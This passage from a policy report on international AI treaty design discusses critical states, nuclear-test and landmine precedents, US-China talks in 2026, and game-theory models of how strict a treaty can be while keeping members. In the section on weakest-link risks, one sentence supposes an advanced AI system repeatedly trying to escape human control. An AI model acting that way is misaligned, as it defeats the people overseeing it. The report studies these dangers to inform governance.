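Better algorithms would make a list of essential states based on computing power go out of date sooner. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the computing power needed today would have enough in a little over two years. The paper's range of five to fourteen months per halving gives a wait of about one and a half to four years.

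Open-weight models create a further difficulty because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. This seems inconsistent with its seven-month figure for China, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Such estimates depend heavily on which models and dates one compares.

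Publishing a dangerous model can make the list of critical states much longer. Before publication, the government of the developer's home country may be able to stop it. Afterwards, every country where someone could misuse a copy becomes a possible source of harm, and no government can recall the copies. So a treaty with few members has to control the publication of models as well as their training.

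### The test-ban treaty and its 44 required states

Drafters could list the critical states in the treaty's minimum participation clause, so that all of them must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. States that ratify early then don't have to restrain themselves while a rival carries on, but any listed state can block the treaty by refusing to ratify.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in September 1996, shows what can go wrong. Some of the nuclear powers would not accept it unless India, Israel and Pakistan were bound too. The negotiators didn't want to name those three alone, so they used a general criterion, requiring ratification by 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

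The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until certain states, including India, ratify it. India objected that this condition put pressure on it to accept a treaty it had rejected, and it blocked agreement at the negotiating conference in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the condition remained, and India still hasn't signed.

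By the end of 2025, nearly 180 states had ratified the treaty, including 35 of the required 44. Of the other nine, India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favor, 51 against, and 67 needed for approval.

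The criterion also covered states that worried no one, such as Colombia, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had research reactors but no weapons programmes. Each received the same veto as the United States, and Colombia didn't ratify until 2008. An AI treaty that required ratification by every country with a large data centre would repeat this mistake.

The test ban has still achieved something. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea is known to have held one. The treaty isn't the only reason, since Russia and the United States had stopped testing before it opened for signature. But its members built a worldwide network of seismic and other monitoring stations without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. They can't yet demand an inspection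 at a suspected test site, because that right begins only when the treaty enters into force.

An AI treaty could start its monitoring early in the same way. Its drafters should also keep the list of states that must ratify very short. If the treaty would be useless without a country, that country already has a veto in practice, so requiring it to ratify gives away little. Requiring any other country to ratify lets it block a treaty that could have worked without it.

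### Two treaties without the main holders

The negotiators of two other weapons treaties took the opposite risk. Canada invited governments to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. The treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in March 1999 without China, India, Pakistan, Russia or the United States.

Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. The Landmine Monitor, a project that tracks the treaty's effects, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. By 2024 the number had risen back above 6,000. Myanmar, which is outside the treaty, had the most casualties that year.

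The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons could also enter into force without any particular state. A group that included Austria, Brazil and Mexico pushed for it, 122 states adopted it in 2017, and it took effect in January 2021 after 50 ratifications. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The nine countries that do had about 12,200 warheads at the start of 2025, and none has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable. It also requires members to help victims of nuclear use and testing, and some banks and pension funds have cited it when they stopped investing in weapons makers.

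The landmine treaty did more than the nuclear ban because landmines mostly harm the country they are in. If Mozambique clears its mines, Mozambican farmers are safer whatever Russia does. But a country that has renounced nuclear weapons can still suffer from a nuclear war between others. A ban on frontier training that only non-developers joined would resemble the nuclear ban.

Even the landmine treaty depends on states outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Their withdrawals suggest that careful states can be the first to adopt restraint and then abandon it when they feel threatened by a careless neighbour. This could happen sooner with AI, because military planners may value a lead of a few months.

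### Start with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. In 2025 it proposed an agreement that the United States and China would lead. PauseAI would also begin with those two countries. The argument for starting with them is that no other country is close to the frontier of AI, and that two governments have fewer positions to reconcile than a hundred.

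The United States and China also share some fears. A document from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that either government could mistake an AI-assisted cyber attack for deliberate escalation by the other, and that small groups might use AI to develop biological weapons. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

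Such a protocol might be hard to reconcile with China's approach to publishing models. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was using open-source AI to win over other countries. A government can't give a model to the whole world and also keep it from terrorists. If the two sides want to base a treaty on preventing non-state misuse, they will have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

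American officials disagree about what their country's lead means for talks. Bessent said that China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead, and that he didn't think there would be talks if China were leading. Trump drew almost the opposite conclusion in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. The seven-month estimate weakens Trump's argument, since a rival that close could soon produce the same dangers. It also means the leverage Bessent describes may not last long.

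The talks have had sceptics from the start. Semafor found after the May visit that even supporters of a channel were wary of trusting China, while others thought dialogue could backfire, and the disagreement didn't follow party lines.

The record of 2026 is easy to overstate, because officials have described more than their governments have put in writing.

| Meeting | What governments published | What officials said |
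|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A Chinese spokesman's statement that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI | Bessent described a protocol against misuse by non-state actors |
| Washington, September | Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November | Trump refused to put "brakes" on American AI |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | China's summary promised greater cooperation on AI | Trump announced "joint guardrails"; Bessent described an understanding on military decisions |
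| Florida, 14–15 December | The G20 has not yet met | Another meeting between Trump and Xi is likely |

In May, China and the United States agreed only to talk about AI. The Chinese spokesman's announcement, which Xinhua carried in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), included no rules for developers. Officials from both countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Roytburg reported that the two sides had held a first dialogue under the May agreement by 24 September. That day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

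Two days later, both governments announced the incident channel. This was the firmest written commitment of the year, though it concerns communication and doesn't restrict what anyone may build. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help prepare for a treaty, since negotiators can't write a rule about test results until they agree on the tests.

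The Shenzhen meeting produced the boldest language. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no further details, according to WGCU, which carried a report by the American broadcaster NPR. He also told the television network NBC that guardrails would be a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* took this from the Reuters news agency. The reported "minimum guardrails" therefore reflect a remark by Trump, but there is no text yet.

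The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official summary included a promise of greater AI cooperation. The White House had not published its own summary by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, adopted a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* lists the declaration's subjects as strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, with no mention of AI.

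Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 was narrower, saying only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their written summaries, so officials can now cite it.

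Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agreed with the understanding but told VOA that commanders need clear rules on which decisions humans must make. Otherwise they may rely on a machine's recommendation under the pressure of war. Bessent spoke of a "major military operation", and the two armed forces could easily disagree about what counts as major.

The talks are closely tied to trade. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted reports that the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating most of the work on AI. Those teams meet often, which helps, but they argue about chip exports and tariffs. A trade dispute could therefore interrupt the safety talks, or one side could offer safety concessions to get better chips. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened to respond.

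Even if Trump and Xi agreed on a text, the United States might not ratify it. The opposition Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised. Their victory could help or hinder an AI treaty. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called for a ban on superintelligence, but ratification would still need the votes of 67 senators. The two governments could choose a non-binding agreement instead, which would be quicker to conclude but easier to abandon.

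The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* reported that Trump was likely to meet Xi there for the fourth time since May.

### Start with like-minded allies

Others would begin with countries that already trust each other. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, restrict its rivals' access to them, and build a lead in powerful AI. It would then offer the benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. Amodei was writing mainly about protecting democracy, but the same coalition could also set safety rules. Bessent described a similar approach in May, saying that American best practices and values should be put into AI and then rolled out "to the world".

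Allies could accept much stricter inspections than rivals would. Their intelligence services already share secrets, and safety institutes in countries such as Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have worked together since 2024. An alliance that included Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would also control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and minerals, is based on the same idea.

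The weakness is that the allies' lead is short. If they use it to slow down and make their systems safer, China may catch up within a few months. If they race further ahead instead, the treaty may not make anyone safer. Much then depends on whether chip controls can lengthen the lead. According to Asia Times (2026), the prevailing view in China is that more controls will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. China has an interest in making this argument, but the work on a Chinese lithography machine gives it some support.

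A coalition designed to outcompete China would be hard for China to join later. If its members hope to expand the treaty, they should separate the safety rules from the measures meant to keep China behind.

### Start with middle powers

Countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea could act without waiting for either leader. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a general case for this at Davos in January 2026. He argued that middle powers should work together, including on AI, because each would be weak negotiating alone with a great power.

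These governments have reason to act, since they would suffer from a catastrophe they have little power to prevent. Similar governments also led the efforts to ban landmines and nuclear weapons. They could agree on definitions, train inspectors and draft a complete treaty. Having that draft ready could save months if the United States and China decided to join after an accident or a change of government.

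Middle powers can't satisfy the critical-state test on their own. If every country except the United States and China stopped frontier training tomorrow, the danger would hardly change. A middle-power treaty therefore needs a way to influence the two leaders. Some campaigners would use access to middle powers' markets as leverage, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in principle withhold chipmaking equipment or memory chips. That would be much more confrontational than signing a landmine ban. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and it's hard to imagine them cutting off American AI companies.

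The middle powers may contribute most by making it easier for the leaders to agree. For example, a neutral country could make the treaty possible by hosting inspectors whom neither side would accept from the other, although this wouldn't make the country critical.

### Start with every state

All states can start working together on AI through the United Nations. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without recommending particular policies. The dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss rules, and the Assembly planned the first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can impose duties on a state, and both deal only with non-military AI.

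UN Secretary-General António Guterres has argued that a few countries and companies shouldn't decide the future of AI for everyone. Broad membership would make a treaty more legitimate, and it could also make it safer, since a government that has taken part from the start may be more willing to turn away a developer looking for looser rules. The scientific panel could also narrow the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

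China supports a leading role for the United Nations, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, Asia Times reported. The proposal emphasises development and access to technology, which many poorer countries want more urgently than limits on frontier training. The proposal could give China a large coalition without addressing what Chinese developers build.

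The United States rejects this route. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Trump has since said, according to VOA, that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He objects to global rules in particular, and could still reach an agreement with Xi. For now, a UN treaty on frontier AI would begin without one of its two critical states.

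A universal organisation could still come later. In September 2026, a group of leaders called for an international AI agency, which could be started the way the IAEA was. The IAEA's founding statute was open to every member of the United Nations, but took effect only after 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so none of those five could block it alone. It entered into force in July 1957, nine months after it opened for signature.

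An AI agency couldn't use the IAEA's method for the leading developers while there are only two of them. It would have to require both the United States and China, and accept that either might refuse. But it could use the method for chip suppliers and data-centre hosts. With six states like D, for example, the treaty could require any three.

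## Estimate how strictness affects who joins

A country on the list of critical states may still refuse to join, and each extra duty gives it another reason to. Drafters can't run a negotiation twice with different texts, so they have to estimate which states a stricter version would lose. Economists and political scientists have modeled this problem, mostly for pollution and trade. Some of the models imply that a strict treaty will have about three members. In others, strictness doesn't reduce membership, or even increases it. The results differ because the models use different assumptions about the harm and about what happens when a state stays out.

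### What a good compliance record can hide

Most states keep most of their treaty promises. In the early 1990s several scholars, among them the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that punishment has little to do with this. They attributed most violations to vague texts, weak administrations, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. If they are right, drafters can make an AI treaty strict and deal with violations through advice and technical help.

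Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved much less than it seemed to. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about the same small number in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Governments choose their treaties too, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that the treaty requires little.

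A simple model of a trade treaty shows why more demanding treaties need more enforcement. Two states each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them by the same percentage. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. With the numbers Downs and colleagues chose, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. The largest cut the states can sustain is about 37%, which requires the threat of never cooperating again.

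High compliance with an AI treaty could easily be misleading in the same way. If the treaty required every frontier developer to publish a safety policy, compliance might be close to perfect, because many leading developers already publish one. That would be no evidence that the same governments would obey, or even sign, a rule that stopped a training run.

To judge how much a treaty requires of states, we have to estimate what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when the treaty was signed or a projection of the earlier trend. These baselines give very different results for frontier AI. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, and a treaty caps them at their present size. The cap requires no reduction from the size at signing, but it cuts the largest run to a quarter of its projected size after one year and a sixteenth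 after two. A government deciding whether to join will compare the cap with the projected trend.

### Why strict treaties can stay small

Free riding can keep states out of a strict treaty even when every one of them would gain if all joined. The classic statements of this result are Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and a 1993 article by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco. According to the literature review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), both works showed that without further incentives only a few countries, typically two or three, will join.

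In the standard model, states first decide whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are ten equal states. Each state's effort benefits all ten, so every state gains Q, the total effort. A state that makes effort q also loses q²/2, so each extra unit of effort takes away more than the last. The state's payoff is Q − q²/2.

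When a state acts alone, an extra unit of effort adds 1 to its payoff and subtracts about q, so the state stops at q = 1. If all ten states do this, Q is 10 and each state's payoff is 9.5.

Now suppose k states form a coalition. An extra unit of effort by any member is worth 1 to each of them, or k in all, so every member makes an effort of k. The outsiders still do 1 each. Total effort is then k² + 10 − k, and the payoffs are:

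Member: k²/2 − k + 10

Outsider: k² − k + 9.5

A member that leaves becomes an outsider facing a coalition of k − 1. It has no reason to leave if its payoff now is at least as high as its payoff would be then:

k²/2 − k + 10 ≥ (k − 1)² − (k − 1) + 9.5

This simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only if k is between 1 and 3, so the coalition can't have more than three members.

An outsider that joins becomes a member of a coalition of k + 1. It prefers to stay out if:

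k² − k + 9.5 > (k + 1)²/2 − (k + 1) + 10

This simplifies to k(k − 2) > 0, so k must be more than 2. Only a coalition of three passes both tests. Its members do 3 each, the seven outsiders do 1 each, and Q is 16. If all ten joined and did what was best for the group, they would do 10 each and Q would be 100.

This result depends somewhat on how ties are treated and on the cost and benefit functions. With three members, each gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so a third state is indifferent about joining a coalition of two. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) excludes a coalition of two because it requires outsiders to strictly prefer staying out. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) counts two as stable as well. With other functions, Finus has one example of a stable coalition of two, and Grabisch and colleagues cite work that puts the maximum at four for a common family of functions.

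If each unit of effort were worth ten times as much to every state, the stable coalition would still have only three members. Harstad explains that a larger benefit makes the treaty more valuable but also leads its members to demand more of one another, and these effects cancel out. So a drafter can't assume that governments will join a strict treaty once they realise how serious the danger is.

Whether a state stays in a treaty depends largely on what the other members would do if it left. Suppose all ten states have joined and each does 10, for a payoff of 50. If one leaves and the other nine go on cooperating, they do 9 each and the leaver gets 81.5. If the treaty collapses instead, the leaver gets only 9.5, so nobody would want to leave. Some economists have assumed this kind of collapse and found that an agreement among all countries can last. But the threat of collapse isn't very believable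 in this example, because the remaining nine would get 41.5 each by carrying on and only 9.5 each by giving up.

Harstad describes a less drastic response, in which the remaining members sign a short-term agreement and wait for the missing state to return. Meanwhile they invest less in clean technology, because a country that has already cut its costs can expect a tougher target at the next negotiation. This also hurts the state that left, so leaving becomes less attractive and larger coalitions can hold together. The difficulty for AI is that a state might use the waiting period to build the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

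### Asking for less

Strict treaties are small in the model partly because it assumes that members demand as much of each other as is worthwhile for the group. Finus and Maus showed in *Modesty may pay!* that countries may do better by agreeing on less ambitious targets, because enough extra members join to make up for the weaker targets.

Suppose members of the ten-state treaty agree to do only 35% of their joint optimum. The joint optimum is 10 each, so each does 3.5, Q is 35 and each state's payoff is 28.875. If one state leaves, the joint optimum for the other nine falls to 9 each, so they do 3.15 each, while the leaver does 1. The leaver saves most of its own cost, but Q falls to 29.35 and its payoff falls to 28.85, so it is very slightly better off staying.

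For any share a of the joint optimum, a coalition of k holds together if:

a(2k − 1) − a²k²/2 ≥ 1/2

| Share of joint optimum | Stable members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| 65% | 5 | 3.25 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| 48% | 7 | 3.36 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 |

The column for effort per member shows that the "modest" treaty requires 3.5 from each of its ten members, while the "ambitious" treaty requires 3 from each of its three. By the definition of stringency used for treaties generally, the broad treaty is slightly stricter. It is modest only compared with what ten states could usefully do together. Finus proves that in both of his examples, members' own emissions likewise fall as the target becomes more modest and membership grows. A drafter who hears that a text must be weakened to bring in more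 states should therefore ask what the smaller group would have agreed to.

A treaty can also be too modest. If all ten states did less than 16% of the joint optimum, total effort would be below the 16 that the three-member treaty achieves. Finus finds that states starting without any treaty could, under some conditions, agree to a modest treaty that reduces emissions less than a small, ambitious one would. States that already have a small treaty would avoid this outcome, because outsiders would join the new version only if it reduced total emissions.

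Total effort also drops sharply just above the best target. If the members raise the share from 35% to 36%, one state leaves, and total effort falls from 35 to about 30. Setting the share at 30% has almost the same result, since all ten stay and do 3 each. With equal states, then, erring in either direction reduces total effort by about the same amount. But if the state that left were the United States or China, asking slightly too much would be a far worse mistake than asking slightly too little.

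It can be hard to keep a treaty modest, because its members have an obvious reason to tighten it. Once all ten states have joined, each would get 50 if they all raised their effort to the joint optimum, compared with 28.9 now. But if they tightened the rule, states would leave until only three remained. A framework convention whose later protocols tighten the duties could run into this problem. It might keep its members only if they had a new reason to stay, such as penalties on trade with outsiders.

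### When half the effort achieves nothing

In the example so far, every unit of effort helps, as in many pollution problems, where cutting half the emissions prevents roughly half the damage. Some AI dangers may be different. A safeguard that blocks nine out of ten attempts by an advanced system to escape human control will not contain the system if it can try repeatedly.

Suppose the ten states are safe only if every one of them makes an effort of at least 5, and that effort has no other benefit. This is an extreme form of the weakest-link problem. Under the modest treaty, all ten make an effort of 3.5, at a cost of 6.1 each, and the catastrophe still happens. However much effort three states make under a strict treaty, they also fail to prevent it.

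An effort of 5 costs a state 5²/2, or 12.5. If the other nine are complying, the last state can prevent the catastrophe by complying too, and it will do so if the catastrophe would cost it more than 12.5. Universal compliance is then stable. Universal non-compliance is also stable, because a state gains nothing by making an effort if even one other state isn't complying, since the catastrophe will happen anyway.

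In this example, strictness no longer drives members away. A state has good reason to join a treaty that requires 5 if it expects the others to comply, but no reason to join one that requires 3.5. Higher stakes also help here because they determine whether states cooperate at all, whereas in the earlier example they didn't affect the size of the strict coalition.

States must still trust each other to comply. Suppose a catastrophe would cause each state a loss of 50, and a government thinks that each of the other nine will comply with probability p, independently of the rest. It should comply only if p⁹ × 50 is more than 12.5, so p must be above about 86%. If only one other state's compliance mattered, the threshold would be 25%. A government therefore needs more confidence in each state as the number of critical states grows.

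A single sceptical government can also ruin the treaty. Suppose a government agrees that it would lose 50 in the catastrophe but thinks there is only a 20% chance of one if states carry on as they are. Its expected loss is 10, less than the 12.5 it would lose by complying. It will refuse even if it fully trusts every other state to comply, and once the others know this, they have no reason to comply either.

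Experiments with people suggest that beliefs about the odds matter in much this way. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave groups of six students €40 each and ten rounds in which to contribute to a shared fund. If a group failed to collect €120, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. Half of the ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one in ten did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

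### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg used a similar game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten each received 20 chips to contribute or keep, ten worth €0.10 and ten worth €1. If a group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

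When players knew that the threshold was 150, most groups reached it. Groups also did well when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Groups still tended to agree on ambitious targets, but they contributed so little that they usually missed even the bottom of the range.

If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, a player who adds that chip saves herself €15. If the threshold could be anywhere across a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth about 15 cents to her, less than the €1 she would give up by contributing one of her more valuable chips. Contributing it would still benefit the group of ten as a whole, but each player is better off leaving it to the others.

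In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges. Behaviour changed sharply at a certain level of uncertainty. Below it, groups often avoided the disaster, and above it they almost always failed. So a modest improvement in the science could make a great difference, but only if it reduced uncertainty below that level. The players were students risking a few euros, and they all had the same amount to lose, so the experiment can't show where that level would be for real governments.

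Governments probably know far too little about where the danger from AI starts for cooperation to come easily. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers are likely to lose control of it. Proposed compute thresholds vary widely, partly because they serve different purposes, but also because there is little agreement about where the danger starts. In the experiments, people cooperated well even when they didn't know exactly how bad a disaster would be. Research that narrows down where the disaster begins, for example by testing which capabilities make a system hard to control, may therefore help a treaty more than better estimates of the damage.

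However, Barrett and Dannenberg's players could make up for one another's shortfalls because only the group total mattered. States may not be able to do that with AI. The two cases below show the difference, assuming each of the ten states would lose 40 in a catastrophe.

In one, safety depends on whether total effort reaches a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere from 25 to 75. The states could guarantee their safety by contributing 7.5 units each, at a cost of 28.1 each, which all of them would prefer to certain catastrophe. But a state that cuts its own effort by one unit saves 7 and raises the risk by only two percentage points, an expected loss of 0.8. Every state has the same incentive, so the agreement collapses. It would hold only if scientists could narrow the range to about 46 to 54.

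In the other case, every state must reach the standard itself, and the standard is equally likely to be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5. A state that cuts its effort from 7.5 by one unit still saves 7, but it now raises the risk by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 8. So it won't cut, and all ten can keep doing 7.5.

Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore most damaging when each state can hope that other states' restraint will make up for its own lack of it. A government that believes its own laboratories could cause the catastrophe has a reason to be careful even if it doesn't know exactly where the danger begins, but a government that sees its laboratories as a small part of a worldwide total lacks that reason. Whether a government thinks the danger comes from its own laboratories or from the worldwide total may affect its decision to join as much as how large it thinks the risk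 is.

### When one standard has to fit everyone

Free riding aside, states may disagree about how strict a rule should be. To deal with this, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, proposed starting with the few states that want strict cooperation and admitting others over time. They argued that this greatly reduces the conflict between broad membership and deep cooperation, and checked the claim against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

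A simplified version of their model has eleven states in a line, from state 1, which wants the strictest limit on pollution, to state 11, which wants the loosest. The members vote on one limit for everybody. If all eleven take part from the beginning and a simple majority decides, the members choose the limit that state 6 wants, because state 6 is in the middle. If only states 1 to 5 take part, they choose the limit that state 3 wants.

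Now suppose those five admit the other six, and any change to the limit needs two thirds of the votes. If someone proposes state 6's limit, only states 5 to 11 will prefer it to state 3's, and seven votes out of eleven isn't enough. The newcomers can loosen the limit a little, but because the five joined first, the treaty stays stricter than it would have been if all eleven had chosen the limit at the start.

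An AI treaty that starts with the states keenest on strict rules would have to grow quickly, because those states may not include the United States or China. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, suggests that a regime can become less effective at promoting cooperation as it gains members.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that the trade-off arises only when all members must adopt the same policy, as models like this one assume. Suppose two states want a clean lake and a third doesn't much care. Letting the first two pollute more wouldn't win over the third, which wants to pollute more itself and would rather the others polluted less. All three can gain from a treaty that sets tight limits for the first two and a looser one for the third, as long as the looser limit is still below what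 the third would have polluted without the treaty.

Gilligan illustrates this with five states bargaining over pollution. Without a treaty, four of them would each pollute at a level of 1, and the fifth at 2. One of the four proposes a treaty, which takes effect only if every invited state accepts.

| Treaty | Proposer | Each of the other three careful states | Reluctant state | Total pollution |
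|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| With all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

When the treaty includes the reluctant state, the proposer asks more of the three other careful states. They still support the treaty because they gain so much from the reluctant state's pollution cut. The proposer cuts its own pollution slightly less, but total pollution falls by more than a third.

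The model depends heavily on the rule that every invited state must accept. The reluctant state would be better off if the other four went ahead without it, because it could then benefit from their restraint without restraining itself. It joins only because refusing would delay the treaty for everyone. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation and notes that real treaties don't usually require every relevant state to ratify.

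This seriously limits Gilligan's larger claim. In the ten-state example, all the states want exactly the same thing, so giving them different standards would achieve nothing, yet a strict treaty still can't keep more than three members. Gilligan shows that when states disagree over how strict to be, a treaty needn't drop to the standard its least willing member would accept, but he doesn't show that separate standards would stop states from free riding.

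Whether separate standards would work for AI depends on how the states' risks combine. A smaller cut from a reluctant state is worth accepting if the risks add up, but not if everyone's safety depends on the least careful state. Governments may also refuse a looser limit for a rival even when it would make them safer, because the rival could use the extra freedom to get ahead. Gilligan's model leaves out this concern, since its states care about the harm that reaches them and not about whether another state gains an advantage.

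### How well the assumptions fit AI

**Equal states.** Most of these models assume that states are alike, which isn't true in frontier AI. The differences can make the outlook better or worse. The limit of three members in the example doesn't depend on how many states there are. If only two states matter, a fully ambitious treaty between them is stable, because each would get a payoff of 2 inside it and 1.5 outside. So the theory is fairly encouraging for a treaty between the United States and China, at least until more countries reach the frontier, even though it is very discouraging for one among ten equal polluters.

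Inequality between countries can also produce large treaties that achieve little. Grabisch and colleagues describe a study by Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw in which large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that gained a lot from polluting and suffered little from pollution. Those countries contributed little, so emissions hardly fell. An AI treaty that attracted only states without frontier developers would have the same weakness.

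The basic models leave out side payments, so a state that gains a lot from a treaty can't pay a reluctant one to join. In AI, such payments could be chips, access to advanced models, or investment in data centres. Harstad notes that when countries are very different, payments may be necessary for a large coalition. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) assumes that states can make payments of any size and build larger agreements out of smaller ones. In that model, an agreement that covers every state never breaks up once the states have reached it. Heitzig proves that they do reach it in some cases, for example when there are only three of them. Whether a larger group could keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever is an open question.

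Unlimited payments are a very generous assumption. Finus points out that each donor can hold back in the hope that others will pay, and that countries had run up large arrears under the environmental treaties that provided for payments. Paying a state in chips could also make it more dangerous if it later left the treaty.

In the ten-state model, nobody can cheat. States openly join or stay out, and members do what they agreed. Downs and colleagues allow for cheating in their tariff model, but tariffs are public, and the injured state can respond soon after a tariff changes. A government could hide an AI training run for months, and the resulting system might give it a lead that no later punishment would remove.

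Rivalry makes this more important. In the earlier treaty between two states, each makes an effort of 2 and gets a payoff of 2. If one secretly drops to an effort of 1 while the other keeps its promise, the cheat gains 0.5, for a payoff of 2.5. If the states are also competing, each loses half a point for every unit by which its effort exceeds the other's, and gains half a point for every unit by which it falls short. Without a treaty, each would then make an effort of only 0.5 and get a payoff of 0.875. The treaty still gives each state 2, a gain of 1.125, which is more than twice what it gained from the treaty without rivalry. But a state that secretly drops to 0.5 now gets 3.125, so the gain from cheating has also more than doubled, to 1.125. Two rivals in this position have good reason to want a strict treaty, but each also has good reason to refuse to sign one unless it can check what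 the other is doing.

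## Check the estimate against past treaties

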